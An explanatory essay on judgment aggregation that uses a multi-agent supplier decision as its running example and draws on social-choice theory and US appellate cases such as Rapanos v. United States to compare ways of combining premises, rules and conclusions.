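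Suppose the orchestrator gives nine workers the supplier's file and asks them about a, b, c and the rule "if a and b then c". The counting argument extends to two premises. The conclusion must tolerate at least as many dissenters as the two premises and the rule tolerate combined. The rule therefore needs at least (n − m_a) + (n − m_b) + m_c votes, where n is the number of workers and m_a, m_b and m_c are the votes needed to accept a, b and c.

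| Votes needed for each premise | Votes needed for the conclusion | Votes needed for the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 7 |
| 7 | 5 | 9 |
| 6 | 5 | no number is enough |
| 5 | 1 | 9 |

If each premise needs 8 of the 9 votes and the conclusion needs 5, the rule needs 7. When 8 workers accept a, 8 accept b and 7 accept the rule, at most four workers reject any of these, so at least five accept all three and therefore c. If each premise needs only 7 votes, as many as four workers may reject a or b, so the rule must be unanimous. If the premises need only simple majorities, the rule must still be unanimous, and the conclusion must pass if a single worker accepts it.

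If six of the nine workers reason like workers 2 and 3 and the thresholds are 8, 5 and 7, both premises pass unanimously, but the rule and the proposal to sign each get three votes and fail. The company doesn't sign, and the record correctly describes the supplier as secure and affordable and shows that the workers rejected the rule. This is clearly better than the false security report that an external rule might have led to.

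However, a premise that needs 8 votes fails when two of the nine workers doubt it, and under a quota rule the group then accepts its negation. If two workers doubt the supplier's security and the other seven want to sign, the group's recorded answers are "security inadequate, price within budget, sign". These are consistent, because the one-way rule doesn't make security necessary, but they would be hard to defend to an auditor. The group could instead leave a question open when neither side reaches a high threshold. Its answers would remain consistent, but a manager who asked whether the supplier was secure would get no answer.

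The other drawback is that the group reaches c by voting on c directly, without deriving it from anything. Dietrich grants that one may object to this, since the members' reasons for accepting a conclusion are arguably relevant to whether the group should accept it. He replies that separate votes are harder for both members and agenda setters to manipulate. An agenda setter can reverse a premise-based result by replacing the premises.

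### Rules that run both ways

The orchestrator's actual rule is "c if and only if a and b", which also makes security and price necessary for signing. Dietrich proves that accepting a two-way rule always requires a unanimous vote. If the rule links only two propositions, those two can have any threshold as long as they share it. If it links three or more, and none appears on both sides, each of them also requires unanimity. The orchestrator's rule links three, so a, b, c and the rule itself would all need every vote.

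The two directions of the rule can be satisfied together only if every proposition requires unanimity. Write t for the number of dissenters a proposition can have and still be accepted, and r for the rule. "If c then a" requires t_a ≥ t_c + t_r, and "if c then b" requires t_b ≥ t_c + t_r. "If a and b then c" requires t_c ≥ t_a + t_b + t_r. Substituting the conditions on a and b into the one on c gives t_c ≥ 2t_c + 3t_r, which is possible only if t_c and t_r are both zero, and then t_a and t_b are zero too. So with nine workers, one who doubts the supplier's security is enough to make the group find it inadequate, and one who cares about delivery is enough to stop the group from accepting the rule.

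A single two-way rule also affects the other rules on the agenda. Dietrich's *The possibility of judgment aggregation for network agendas*, an earlier version of the same work, describes a company board whose members disagree about whether demand for an old brand will decline, whether to launch a new one and whether to spend more on marketing. They also disagree about three links between these questions, one of which runs both ways: "spend more on marketing if and only if demand will decline". Under majority voting, the board accepts two of the links but answers the three questions in a way that violates both. Under the conditions in the 2010 paper, all three links need unanimity, including the two that run one way. None has unanimous support, so the board would adopt no links and could settle the three questions by majority.

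Dietrich observes that a group can split a two-way rule into its parts and vote on them separately. In the supplier example, these are "if c then a", "if c then b" and "if a and b then c". As long as all three are on the agenda, the thresholds stay at unanimity, but the votes show which parts members reject. Workers 2 and 3 would accept that security and price are necessary but deny that they are enough, which a single vote on the whole rule wouldn't show.

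The orchestrator could also put only the necessary conditions to the vote. With nine workers, 7 votes for signing and 7 for each of the two rules would be compatible with simple majorities on security and price. Once those rules pass, the group cannot sign with a supplier it has found insecure. It also has no rule for when to sign, so that decision depends entirely on the vote on c.

### The doctrine as a premise

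A group can lower the thresholds if it doesn't require a separate vote on the conclusion. Dietrich and Mongin study this case by marking some propositions on the agenda as premises and requiring the group to decide each premise by the votes on that premise alone. For the other propositions, they require only that the group accept whatever every member accepts. Their theorem identifies the agendas on which even these requirements force the group to copy one member's answers on the premises. Whether the contract case has such an agenda depends on how the group treats the doctrine.

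In Mongin's analysis, the impossibility returns if the doctrine is a classical formula and the court votes on it as a premise, along with validity and breach. The court avoids the impossibility if the doctrine is external. It also avoids it if the doctrine is internal and uses a subjunctive "if and only if", whether or not the court counts the doctrine as a premise. The court can keep the classical formula on the agenda and still avoid the impossibility as long as the formula isn't a premise, which fits a panel that comes to agree on the law informally. For an external doctrine, the choice between the classical and the subjunctive reading makes no difference, since nobody denies the doctrine.

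A small change to the supplier example shows what goes wrong in the classical case. Suppose worker 1 doubts the supplier's security, so it accepts b and the rule but rejects a and c. Workers 2 and 3 answer as before, so all three now refuse to sign. If the group is as cautious as possible and accepts only what everybody accepts, it accepts b and rejects a, the rule and c. But in classical logic, a group that rejects a and the rule must accept c, so it would have to sign a contract that all three workers refuse. The cautious procedure is safe under an external rule, where rejections never force an acceptance. If the rule is instead a subjunctive conditional, rejecting it along with a does not commit the group to c.

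Mongin concludes that the only model of doctrine to exclude is the classical formula on the agenda. He thinks an external doctrine is usually the best model and an internal subjunctive one is sometimes appropriate.

Even when a group escapes the impossibility, majority voting can lead it to a conclusion that every member rejects. Suppose three members vote on a, b and the rule, and the group derives c from the results. Member 1 accepts a and b but denies the rule, member 2 denies only b, and member 3 denies only a. All three reject c, yet a, b and the rule each pass two to one, so the group accepts c. This could not happen with two premises and a shared rule. Once members can dispute the rule, it acts as a third premise, and three majorities need not have a member in common.

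Higher thresholds fix this, though they can be lower than those used before. Suppose nine workers vote, and security and price each need 6 votes to pass while the rule needs 7. If the rule passes, the orchestrator uses it to derive c, and if it fails, the workers vote on c directly. When a, b and the rule all pass, at most 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 workers reject any of them, so at least one worker accepts all three and therefore c. The orchestrator therefore never signs when all nine workers reject c. With simple majorities on the premises, the rule would again need unanimous support, as with the judges in the contract case.

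This procedure brings back the motive to misreport a premise, since the answers on a and b again affect c. But critics of the rule can now defeat it more directly, with three honest votes against it, whereas a false report on security needs the support of four workers.

### The step that nobody votes on

All these procedures assume that a member who accepts a, b and "if a and b then c" has to accept c. One might want to have the members vote on that too. Lewis Carroll's short dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) describes what happens then.

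The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. It does not yet accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to grant that if the two premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise agrees and has him write this down in a notebook as a third premise. It then points out that somebody might accept all three premises and still not accept the conclusion. So Achilles needs it to grant that if those three are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise grants that too and has him write it down, and months later Achilles is still adding premises.

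The orchestrator would do no better by asking nine workers whether c follows from a, b and the rule. Carroll stated no moral, but the usual one is that a reasoner has to draw the conclusion, and adding a premise is no substitute for doing so.

The members can still discuss the orchestrator's rule. Worker 2 can dispute it by pointing to late deliveries, whereas the Tortoise has no such objection about the triangle. Only the last step of inference has to be taken without being put to the members as a proposition.

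Voting on the rule also leaves the meaning of "if" unsettled. The central bank's board can consistently reject growth, inflation and "if growth, then inflation" when "if" is read subjunctively, but not when it is read as a material conditional. Its members never voted on which reading to use. They could, but somebody would still need a logic to check the result. In a pipeline, whoever writes the consistency check chooses the reading, probably without noticing.

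A worker may accept a, b and "if a and b then c" and still answer no to c. If the rule were external, the worker might reject c because it disagreed with the rule, but this worker has accepted the rule. It may have an unstated objection, such as the delivery date, so the orchestrator should ask. If it has no objection, it has made a mistake, and adding another question to the ballot won't correct it.

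## Choosing one rule among several

When the workers vote down a connection rule, the orchestrator doesn't know which rule to use instead. Suppose worker 1 would sign (c) if and only if the supplier's security is adequate (a) and its price is within budget (b). Worker 2 would also require timely delivery (s), and worker 3 now thinks adequate security is enough. The orchestrator proposes "c if and only if a and b", which loses two to one because worker 2 finds it too lax and worker 3 finds it too strict. All three agree that the supplier is secure and affordable, but they have no rule for deciding whether to sign.

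Yet the rejected rule was the natural compromise. At least workers 1 and 3 would sign with a supplier that is secure and affordable. Only worker 3 would sign with one that is secure but over budget, and nobody would sign with an insecure one. So the rejected rule gives the result a majority wants, whatever the file contains.

Voting on each of the three rules separately doesn't help, because each gets one vote and fails. If one vote were enough, all three would pass, and they give conflicting conclusions about any supplier that is secure and affordable but late.

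Majority voting can also pass rules that conflict. Suppose the orchestrator proposes two one-way rules, and worker 3 reads the delivery schedule differently from the others:

| | Secure and affordable? | Late? | "If secure and affordable, sign" | "If late, do not sign" | Sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Worker 2 | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Worker 3 | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
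| Majority | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Worker 3 can accept both rules because it expects this supplier to be on time. But the majority also accepts that the supplier will be late, so one of its rules requires signing and the other forbids it. Higher thresholds, like those for a single rule, could prevent the contradiction but would also make it more likely that no rule passes. The orchestrator would do better to ask the workers to compare the rules.

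### Rules as ways of sorting cases

Political scientists who study courts compare rules by the cases where their outcomes differ. In the case-space model, a case is a point in a space of possible facts, and a rule assigns an outcome to every point. Cameron and Kornhauser (2017), in *What Courts Do ... And How To Model It*, give the example of a speed limit. The case is the speed of a car, and the limit divides possible speeds into lawful and unlawful. Two limits give different results only for cars travelling at speeds between them. They say the model also fits officials who decide on applications and teachers who grade exams, so it should fit a company choosing suppliers.

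Suppose the file gives each supplier a security score from 0 to 1, and the workers disagree only about the lowest score at which the company should sign. Their thresholds are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9.

| Supplier's score | Worker 1 (0.6) | Worker 2 (0.7) | Worker 3 (0.9) | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 0.65 | sign | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 0.80 | sign | sign | refuse | sign |
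| 0.95 | sign | sign | sign | sign |

A majority signs whenever the score is at least 0.7, which is the median threshold. The average threshold is about 0.73, so a company that used it would refuse a supplier scoring 0.72 even though two of the three workers would sign. Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If worker 3 claims a threshold of 0.99, the average rises to about 0.76, but the median stays at 0.7.

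The 0.7 rule also wins a vote against either of the others. Worker 3 disagrees with the 0.7 rule about suppliers scoring from 0.7 up to 0.9, and with the 0.6 rule about those suppliers and the ones between 0.6 and 0.7, so it prefers 0.7 to 0.6. By the same reasoning, worker 1 prefers 0.7 to 0.9. A vote between 0.6 and 0.9 is harder to predict because it depends on worker 2, who disagrees with each rule about a different range of scores. Worker 2's choice would depend on how many suppliers it expects in each range and how bad it thinks each kind of mistake is.

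### A rule that no worker holds

With a single score, there is always a worker in the middle, or two if the number of workers is even. With several issues, there may be no such worker. Suppose worker 1 would sign with any secure supplier, worker 2 with any affordable one and worker 3 with any punctual one, each regardless of the other two issues. Separate votes again reject all three rules.

If the workers skip the rules and vote on c for each supplier, they always reach a decision. Worker 1's vote on c matches its answer on a, worker 2's matches its answer on b, and worker 3's matches its answer on s. If they agree about the facts, the company therefore signs exactly when at least two of a, b and s favour the supplier, which is a definite rule that no worker holds.

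Lax (2007), in *Constructing Legal Rules on Appellate Courts*, uses the case-space model to ask whether a court can establish meaningful rules when its judges prefer different ones. He shows that there is always a collegial rule that captures what the majority wants, and that there is a median rule even when no single judge is the median.

One can see in what sense "at least two" lies in the middle by counting cases. Three yes-or-no issues give eight kinds of supplier, and each worker can count how many of them a rule decides as it would:

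| Rule | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security only | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Price only | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Delivery only | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| At least two of the three | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If each kind of supplier is equally common and every mistake is equally bad, the "at least two" rule beats each single-issue rule by two votes to one. But an orchestrator that collected rules by asking each worker for its own would never include it among the candidates.

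Without "at least two" on the ballot, the workers may have no stable choice. Suppose worker 1 ranks the rules security, price, delivery, worker 2 ranks them price, delivery, security, and worker 3 ranks them delivery, security, price. Their rankings can differ like this if they consider some mistakes worse than others. Security then beats price, price beats delivery, and delivery beats security, each by two to one. If the orchestrator holds a vote between two of the rules and then puts the winner up against the third, the third always wins, so the orchestrator can choose the rule by choosing the order. If "at least two" is on the ballot and every worker ranks it second, it beats each of the other three and wins in any order.

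Replacing the workers with more consistent ones may not help. *Inconsistency on Multimember Courts* (Miller and Rachmilevitch, 2024) argues that making individual judges more consistent could make the court less so. The paper starts from Kenneth Arrow's conditions for combining rankings: members may hold any preferences, the group follows a unanimous preference, its ranking of any two options depends only on how members rank those two, and no member dictates the result. It proves that no method meeting these conditions also guarantees that the group's preferences become more rational whenever its members' preferences do.

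A rule that follows the majority on every case can still lose a majority vote against another rule. Suppose five workers consider three kinds of supplier. Worker 1 would sign only with the first kind, worker 2 only with the second and worker 3 only with the third, while workers 4 and 5 would sign with all of them. Each kind gets three votes out of five, so if the workers vote on each kind separately, the company signs with all three. But if the orchestrator asks the workers to choose between signing with all three kinds and signing with none, workers 1, 2 and 3 should choose none, since each of them objects to two of the three. Voting theorists call this Anscombe's paradox. It cannot happen with three workers who agree on how much each kind of case matters. At most one of them is outvoted on any given case, so two of them cannot both be outvoted on more than half the cases.

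The rule that emerges also depends on the size of the panel. Nordén (2016), in *The Structure of Norms and Legal Uncertainty*, studies judges who may apply different legal norms and who vote on outcomes or on the elements of a norm, but never on the norm itself. He argues that a panel systematically changes the norm that people face. For instance, suppose 40 per cent of a large pool of workers would refuse a late supplier and the rest would sign. If the company asks one worker at random, the chance of refusal is 40 per cent. With majority voting, it falls to about 35 per cent for three workers and about 27 per cent for nine, even though nobody in the pool has changed their mind.

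### How coherent a collective rule can be

A worker who cares only about security can defend its rule by arguing that a data breach costs more than a late delivery. Nobody in the example has a similar argument for "at least two of the three", which is also more complicated than any of the rules it replaces. Landa and Lax (2009), in *Legal Doctrine on Collegial Courts*, examine how having several judges affects the coherence, determinacy and complexity of legal doctrine, and identify conditions under which courts produce doctrine with these attributes. According to Duck-Mayr (2022), in *Explaining legal inconsistency*, the judges in Landa and Lax's model agree on the intermediate findings but each has a preferred rule. The court's rule can then depend on whether the judges vote on rules or on cases, and the court may be unable to have the same type of rule as an individual judge.

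Both problems appear if the orchestrator builds a rule out of requirements. Suppose it asks the three single-issue workers whether the company should require adequate security, then a price within budget, then timely delivery. Each requirement loses two to one. The resulting rule requires nothing, so the company would sign with a supplier that is insecure, over budget and late, which all three workers would refuse. Voting on c never produces that result.

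Landa and Lax connect the problems of combining different rules with those that arise when a court applies one fixed rule. The insecure, expensive and late supplier shows how close the two are. Say that a worker has no objection on an issue if the supplier does well on it or the worker doesn't care about it:

| | No objection on security | No objection on price | No objection on delivery | Sign? |
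|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Worker 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Worker 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

This is the same pattern as in the pay-rise example, except that the employees disagreed about the facts and the workers disagree about the rule. If the orchestrator records only whether each worker objects on each issue, it can't distinguish these two kinds of disagreement, which need different remedies. Checking the supplier's file more closely might settle whether the supplier is secure, but not whether security matters to the decision.

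Duck-Mayr's own model allows both kinds of disagreement at once. His example is the American law on police stops. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), an officer watched three men who seemed to be preparing to rob a store, then stopped and frisked them. A judge must decide how much suspicion such facts support, and then whether that much suspicion justifies that kind of stop. Judges can disagree about either step. Duck-Mayr shows that a court's doctrine can become inconsistent even if each judge reasons sensibly, never counting stronger grounds for suspicion against the police. Lower courts may then find that the court has upheld one stop and struck down another that was no more intrusive and that, in the court's own terms, rested on greater suspicion.

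A company's purchasing log could look just as odd, showing that it accepted a supplier rated "good" on security and refused an otherwise identical one rated "excellent". This happens because the rule is stated in terms that the workers apply differently. The orchestrator could instead describe past decisions by facts in the file, such as whether an outside auditor has checked the supplier's systems in the past year. If adding a favourable fact never turns any worker against a supplier, it can't reduce the votes for signing, so decisions described this way stay consistent. Duck-Mayr notes that the higher court could also avoid the problem by accepting the trial court's intermediate findings. Similarly, an orchestrator could have every worker use one worker's security rating, though any mistake in that rating would then affect every vote.

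### Before or after the premises

American appellate courts choose the rule after deciding who wins the case. *Bargaining and Strategic Voting on Appellate Courts* (Parameswaran, Cameron and Kornhauser, 2019) models this as two votes. The judges vote first on who wins, which the median judge decides, and then on the content of the majority opinion. The rule in that opinion must give the result they have already chosen. Only judges on the winning side bargain over the rule, and a majority of the whole court must endorse it before it binds later courts.

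With this order, the first supplier's score can change the rule that the three workers with thresholds of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 write. If the first supplier scores 0.65, workers 2 and 3 refuse it and write the rule together, presumably settling between their own thresholds, say at 0.8. If the first supplier instead scores 0.8, workers 1 and 2 sign it and write the rule, perhaps at 0.65. If the next supplier scores 0.75, the company refuses it under the first rule and signs it under the second, although the workers' views are the same in both cases. If they had chosen between thresholds before seeing any supplier, 0.7 would have won.

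Choosing the rule after the subanswers are known tempts people to pick it for the result it gives. If a supplier is secure and affordable but delivers late, "security only", "price only" and "at least two" all lead to signing, so workers who care only about this purchase are voting on whether to sign. A majority can always decide between signing and refusing, even when majorities prefer rule A to rule B, B to C, and C to A. But the vote is a poor guide to which rule the workers want for the next supplier.

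Choosing a rule early works only if the workers can't guess the subanswers. If everyone knows that the company is already talking to one cheap supplier known for late deliveries, a vote on whether delivery matters is effectively a vote on that supplier. The orchestrator also has to fix the candidate rules and the order of the votes before it reads the subanswers.

The orchestrator could get a rule without asking any worker to propose one. Before anyone opens the file, it could ask each worker what the company should do with each of the eight kinds of supplier and take the majority answer for each kind. This would give the company the rule "at least two of the three". However, the number of questions doubles with each added issue, so ten issues would require 1,024 answers from each worker.

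The main advantage of waiting is that the file may raise an issue nobody had thought of, as delivery did in the original supplier example. The company could let workers propose changes to the rule after reading a file but apply the changes only from the next purchase. Workers would then have less reason to tailor the rule to the supplier in front of them, though the company might have to sign one contract under a rule it has already decided to change.

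## Reaching a conclusion without a common rule

The workers don't have to agree on a rule. The orchestrator can ask each of them whether to sign (c) and count the answers without considering the reasons, even if each worker uses a private rule that the others would reject.

### Agreeing on what to do

In *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* (2006), Christian List imagines a legislature deciding whether to make a natural habitat a national park. Every legislator wants the park, some for the habitat's beauty and others for its biodiversity, its religious significance or the tourists it attracts. Any one of these reasons would be enough to justify the park, but a majority rejects each of them. Under the premise-based procedure, the legislature would therefore reject the park despite unanimous support for it.

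On what List calls the "minimal liberal account," groups should decide only what to do and leave the reasons private. Its defenders think a common reason is often unnecessary, since the park will be the same whatever the preamble contains, and often unattainable. They also think it can do harm. If the legislature declared that it was protecting the habitat out of respect for God's creation, an atheist who had been willing to vote for the park might refuse.

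List takes the idea from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose 1995 article "Incompletely Theorized Agreements" is the best-known defence of it. Sunstein was writing about judges, who have to decide cases together for years without ever settling what justice is. They can often agree that this plaintiff should win, or on a fairly modest principle, while leaving the deeper theory open. (The agreement can also sit at the top. Sunstein notes that people agree that murder is wrong and disagree about abortion.)

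A vote on the conclusion also reflects everything a member thinks is relevant. Worker 2's answer on c reflects the late delivery whether or not anyone asked about delivery. It also reflects considerations that worker 2 could not have stated as a rule. Experienced buyers often know they don't want to deal with a supplier but can't say which general principle the supplier has violated.

A panel that disagrees about the rule can vote on it. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, describe experts who estimate a country's productivity per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, and who all agree that GDP is the product of the other two. If they disagreed about that, the panel could add a variable that equals 1 if GDP is the product and 2 if it is the sum. Each expert's estimates would then only have to fit the relationship that expert chose. Dietrich and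 List suggest that the panel might average the estimates and give the extra variable the value that the most experts choose. This method can represent any dispute about the rule, but somebody has to write down the candidate rules, and each expert has to find their own among them.

When courts vote on outcomes, the losing party also knows that most of the judges thought they should lose. *More votes, more irrationality* (2019) makes a pragmatist argument for voting on outcomes, against a large body of scholarship that prefers voting on reasons, and relies partly on the burden of proof. That burden seems to help the defendant in the contract case, because the plaintiff has to establish both a valid contract and a breach, and two of the three judges think she has not. A supporter of issue-by-issue voting would answer that those two judges have different objections, and that a majority of the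 court rejects each one.

American criminal law accepts this sort of agreement up to a point. In *Schad v. Arizona* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a murder conviction although the trial judge had not required the jurors to agree on whether the killing was premeditated or happened during a robbery. Five justices voted to uphold the conviction, but only four of them agreed on why it was constitutional.

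### Miller's theorem

A group without a common rule may seem to escape the discursive dilemma. The court in the contract case contradicts itself only because a doctrine links validity and breach to damages. If three workers reason by three private rules, the company can record "secure, affordable, don't sign" without contradiction, because it has no rule linking the first two answers to the third.

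The political scientist Michael K. Miller argued in *Judgment Aggregation and Subjective Decision-Making* (2008) that the dilemma remains even when members don't share a rule for reaching the conclusion. Earlier models gave all members the same logical constraints. In Miller's model, as the philosopher Fabrizio Cariani describes it in *Aggregating with Reason(s)* (2013), each member has opinions on the propositions and their own rule for deciding the conclusion from them, though everyone agrees on which proposition is the conclusion. Miller asks whether one can describe the decision purely at the level of the group, so that the group's conclusion fits its own supporting reasons. He proves that in general one cannot. Only a type of unanimity rule can guarantee the fit, and only for a small class of reasoning methods.

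The supplier example shows what goes wrong. Suppose worker 1 signs if and only if the supplier is secure, worker 2 if and only if it is affordable, and worker 3 if and only if it is both. All three find the first supplier secure and affordable, so all three sign. They disagree about the second:

| | Secure? | Affordable? | Worker's own rule | Sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | no | yes | secure | no |
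| Worker 2 | yes | no | affordable | no |
| Worker 3 | yes | yes | secure and affordable | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | | no |

The company has found both suppliers secure and affordable, but it signs with one and refuses the other. Either decision could follow from a rule based on those findings, but no such rule could produce both. An auditor who asked why the second supplier lost could therefore get three workers' reasons but not the company's.

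Higher thresholds short of unanimity don't help, even if the workers happen to share a rule. Suppose nine workers all reason by "sign if and only if secure and affordable" and each premise needs 8 votes. If one worker doubts the security and another doubts the price, both premises pass, but only seven workers would sign. If signing also needs 8 votes, the company refuses this supplier but signs with one that nobody doubts, although it has found both secure and affordable. If signing needs only 7 votes, the company signs when two workers doubt the security and refuses when three do, although it has found the security inadequate in both cases. Requiring unanimity on everything avoids the problem, because all nine workers would sign exactly when all nine accept both premises.

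Suppose worker 9 cares only about security. If worker 9 alone thinks the supplier is over budget, the company doesn't find the price acceptable, but everybody still signs. If worker 1 alone thinks so, the company makes the same findings but doesn't sign. So unanimity works here only if every worker uses the same "and" rule (leaving aside workers who would never sign with anyone).

An "or" rule needs the reverse of unanimous acceptance, so that one vote is enough to accept anything and only a unanimous group can reject it. The rule "at least two of security, price and delivery" works with neither arrangement. Suppose each of three workers finds a different fault and accepts the other two points. All three would sign, but under unanimous acceptance the company has not accepted that the supplier is secure, affordable or punctual. It would make the same findings about a supplier that all three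 workers thought had every fault, and all three would refuse it.

The group must therefore still either derive its conclusion from its votes on the premises, which requires a common rule, or follow its members' conclusions and give up the claim that its findings explain those conclusions. Giving each member a private rule removes the contradiction within one decision, but the group still cannot say what its decisions follow from.

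Miller also applies the result to elections, where voters weigh the issues however they like and then choose a representative. Suppose there are five voters and three issues. Three of the voters each agree with the first party on two issues, a different two for each voter, and the other two voters agree with the second party on everything. The first party wins three to two, although on each issue three of the five voters side with the second. Miller suggests that unanimity is the only procedure that can guarantee that representatives reflect the electorate's opinions, and no large electorate is ever unanimous.

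Cariani points out that Miller's impossibility results rest on two conditions. The group has to decide each proposition by the votes on that proposition alone, and it has to take a position on every proposition. A company that votes only on c drops the second condition. Because it makes no findings, it has none that could fail to explain its decisions.

### What counts as the group's reason

Cariani thinks the usual way of crediting a group with reasons is too narrow. It takes the group's reasons for a conclusion to be its judgments on the premises that entail the conclusion, which assumes that the members have already agreed on which propositions are premises. People often haven't. In one of his examples, a university has to decide whether to start a basketball team, whether to start a volleyball team and whether to buy a new gym. Everyone accepts that two teams would need the gym. One administrator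 wants both teams and concludes from this that the university should buy the gym. Another wants basketball but refuses to pay for a gym, and uses the decision against the gym as a premise for concluding that there should be no volleyball team.

Members who give identical answers can have different reasons for them. One judge may accept p because of q, while another may accept q because of p. Cariani therefore proposes collecting each member's judgments, along with a record of which judgments support which others.

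He gives two cases in which this record would matter. In the first, Bob and Jim are stockbrokers whose client has put equal sums into two companies, Cookbooks and Shoes. Bob expects Cookbooks to gain 10 per cent and Shoes to break even, and Jim expects the reverse. Both conclude that the client's portfolio will gain 5 per cent. In the second, Jodie and Karl see a person far off in a park, and both judge from size and speed that it is a child. Jodie also thinks it is a boy, and Karl thinks it is a girl.

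In both cases, the two people agree on the general claim and disagree on the specific ones. But most people would more readily say that Jodie and Karl together believe they are looking at a child than that the brokers together believe in the 5 per cent. Jodie and Karl have evidence for "child" that doesn't depend on the boy-or-girl question. The brokers' only evidence for 5 per cent is their forecasts, and each thinks the other's are wrong. If they are both right about the winner they picked, the portfolio gains 10 per cent, and if they are both right about the other company, it gains nothing. Cariani says that intuition about the brokers can go either way, and that an incompletely theorized agreement may still be useful to them.

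A standard aggregation rule can't treat the two cases differently, because its only input is the pattern of answers. Cariani wants rules that depend on the reasons and whose output still includes whatever every member accepts.

Agreement between workers with private rules can be sounder than the stockbrokers' agreement. If worker 1 rejects a supplier because it is insecure and worker 2 rejects it because it is late, they may agree that it is both, and each may think the other's reason is irrelevant. But if worker 1 thinks delivery will be fine and worker 2 thinks the security is fine, each disputes the other's facts. They are then more like the stockbrokers, and the orchestrator should have someone reread the file before relying on their agreement.

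### Wetlands without a test

Justices on the US Supreme Court vote on the outcome of a case and may write separately about their reasons. In most cases, at least five of them join one opinion. When they don't, the judgment still settles the case for the parties, but everyone else has to work out what rule it sets.

The federal Clean Water Act restricts the filling of "navigable waters", which it defines as "the waters of the United States". In *Rapanos v. United States* (2006), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether this included wetlands near ditches and drains that emptied into navigable waters miles away. Four justices, in an opinion by Antonin Scalia, said the law reached only relatively permanent bodies of water and wetlands with a continuous surface connection to them. Anthony Kennedy said a wetland needed a "significant nexus" to waters that were navigable or could be made so. The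 other four justices would have deferred to the government agency that claimed authority over the wetlands. Five justices therefore agreed that the lower court had used the wrong test, but no more than four agreed on which test it should have used.

Anyone could still work out how those nine justices would vote on another wetland that the agency claimed:

| The wetland meets | Scalia's four | Kennedy | The four dissenters | Votes for federal control |
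|---|---|---|---|---|
| both tests | yes | yes | yes | 9 |
| only Scalia's test | yes | no | yes | 8 |
| only Kennedy's test | no | yes | yes | 5 |
| neither test | no | no | yes | 4 |

Together, the votes make it enough to satisfy either test, though that was no justice's own view of the law. John Paul Stevens, writing for the dissenters, told the lower courts to apply that rule.

When no reasoning has the support of five justices, *Marks v. United States* (1977) tells lower courts to treat as the Court's holding the position of the justices who joined in the judgment "on the narrowest grounds". This works when one position is a narrower version of another. Suppose worker 1 doesn't mind lateness, worker 2 refuses any late supplier, and worker 3 refuses only those more than a month late. They vote two to one to refuse a supplier that is six weeks late. The narrower ground is "more than a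 month late", and applying it to any other supplier gives the same result as a vote among the three.

Neither position in *Rapanos* is a narrower version of the other. A wetland can affect a river several miles away without a surface connection to it, and it can touch a small permanent stream while having little effect on any navigable river. So "narrowest" had no clear meaning, and the federal appeals courts, which cover different regions, disagreed. The Seventh, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits used Kennedy's test. The Seventh reasoned that his vote would decide nearly every case, and that the cases he would lose eight to one could be ignored in practice. The First, Third and Eighth accepted either test, which meant counting the dissenters' votes even though the *Marks* rule excludes them. The Fifth and Sixth found that the wetlands before them met both tests, so they did not choose between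 them. A landowner with a wet field beside a minor stream could in principle need a federal permit in the First Circuit, which includes Boston, but not in the Seventh, which includes Chicago.

Chief Justice John Roberts had anticipated this. He wrote that it was "unfortunate that no opinion commands a majority" and, The New York Times reported, said the situation could easily have been avoided. He blamed the agencies, which could have written a clearer rule before the case arrived. The content of the rules they wrote later depended on who was president. According to an article on ArcaMax, the Trump administration replaced a 2015 rule with one that largely followed Scalia, and the Biden administration then wrote one that accepted either a significant nexus or a continuous surface connection.

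The lack of a common test affected Michael and Chantell Sackett, who had begun filling in a lot near a lake in Idaho to build a house when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told them to stop and restore the site or face penalties of more than $40,000 a day. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Supreme Court's Wetland Saga Continues* (2023), the Ninth Circuit applied Kennedy's test and upheld the agency's position. The Supreme Court reversed in *Sackett v. EPA* in 2023, seventeen years after *Rapanos*. All nine justices agreed that the law did not cover the Sacketts' land, and this time five agreed on a test. The government must now show that the neighbouring water is relatively permanent and connected to traditional interstate navigable waters, and that the wetland has a continuous surface connection to that water, making it hard to tell where the water ends and the wetland begins.

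No justice in *Sackett* defended the significant nexus test. Kennedy, its only supporter in 2006, had retired in 2018, but the test still applied to landowners in much of the country until 2023. Vote counts like the one in the table depend on who is on the Court, and only three of the nine justices from 2006 were still serving in 2023.

The justices in *Rapanos* were not necessarily wrong to leave the rule open in 2006. To reach five votes, at least one of them would have had to sign a test they thought misread the statute, and a bad test with five votes is harder to get rid of than two tests without a majority. The case does show that the burden of an open rule fell on people other than the justices, whose job was done once they had counted the votes.

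An orchestrator is in a better position than a landowner because it can ask its workers again. Suppose the three single-issue workers refuse a supplier that is secure but expensive and late. If the supplier asks what it would have to change, the orchestrator can show the same workers two revised offers, one with a lower price and one with faster delivery. Either would win a second worker's vote. The supplier gets a usable answer even though the workers never agreed on a rule. That answer holds as long as the company keeps those workers and they keep reasoning the same way.

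### How many reasons to share

List contrasts the minimal liberal view with a "comprehensive deliberative account", on which a group should also decide its reasons collectively and in public. He traces this account to two demands that people ordinarily make of each other, conversability and integrity. Conversability is the ability to justify one's actions with appropriate reasons, and integrity is coherence across issues and over time. After *Rapanos* the Supreme Court fell short of conversability, since nobody could say what the Court, as opposed to each justice, thought a protected wetland was.

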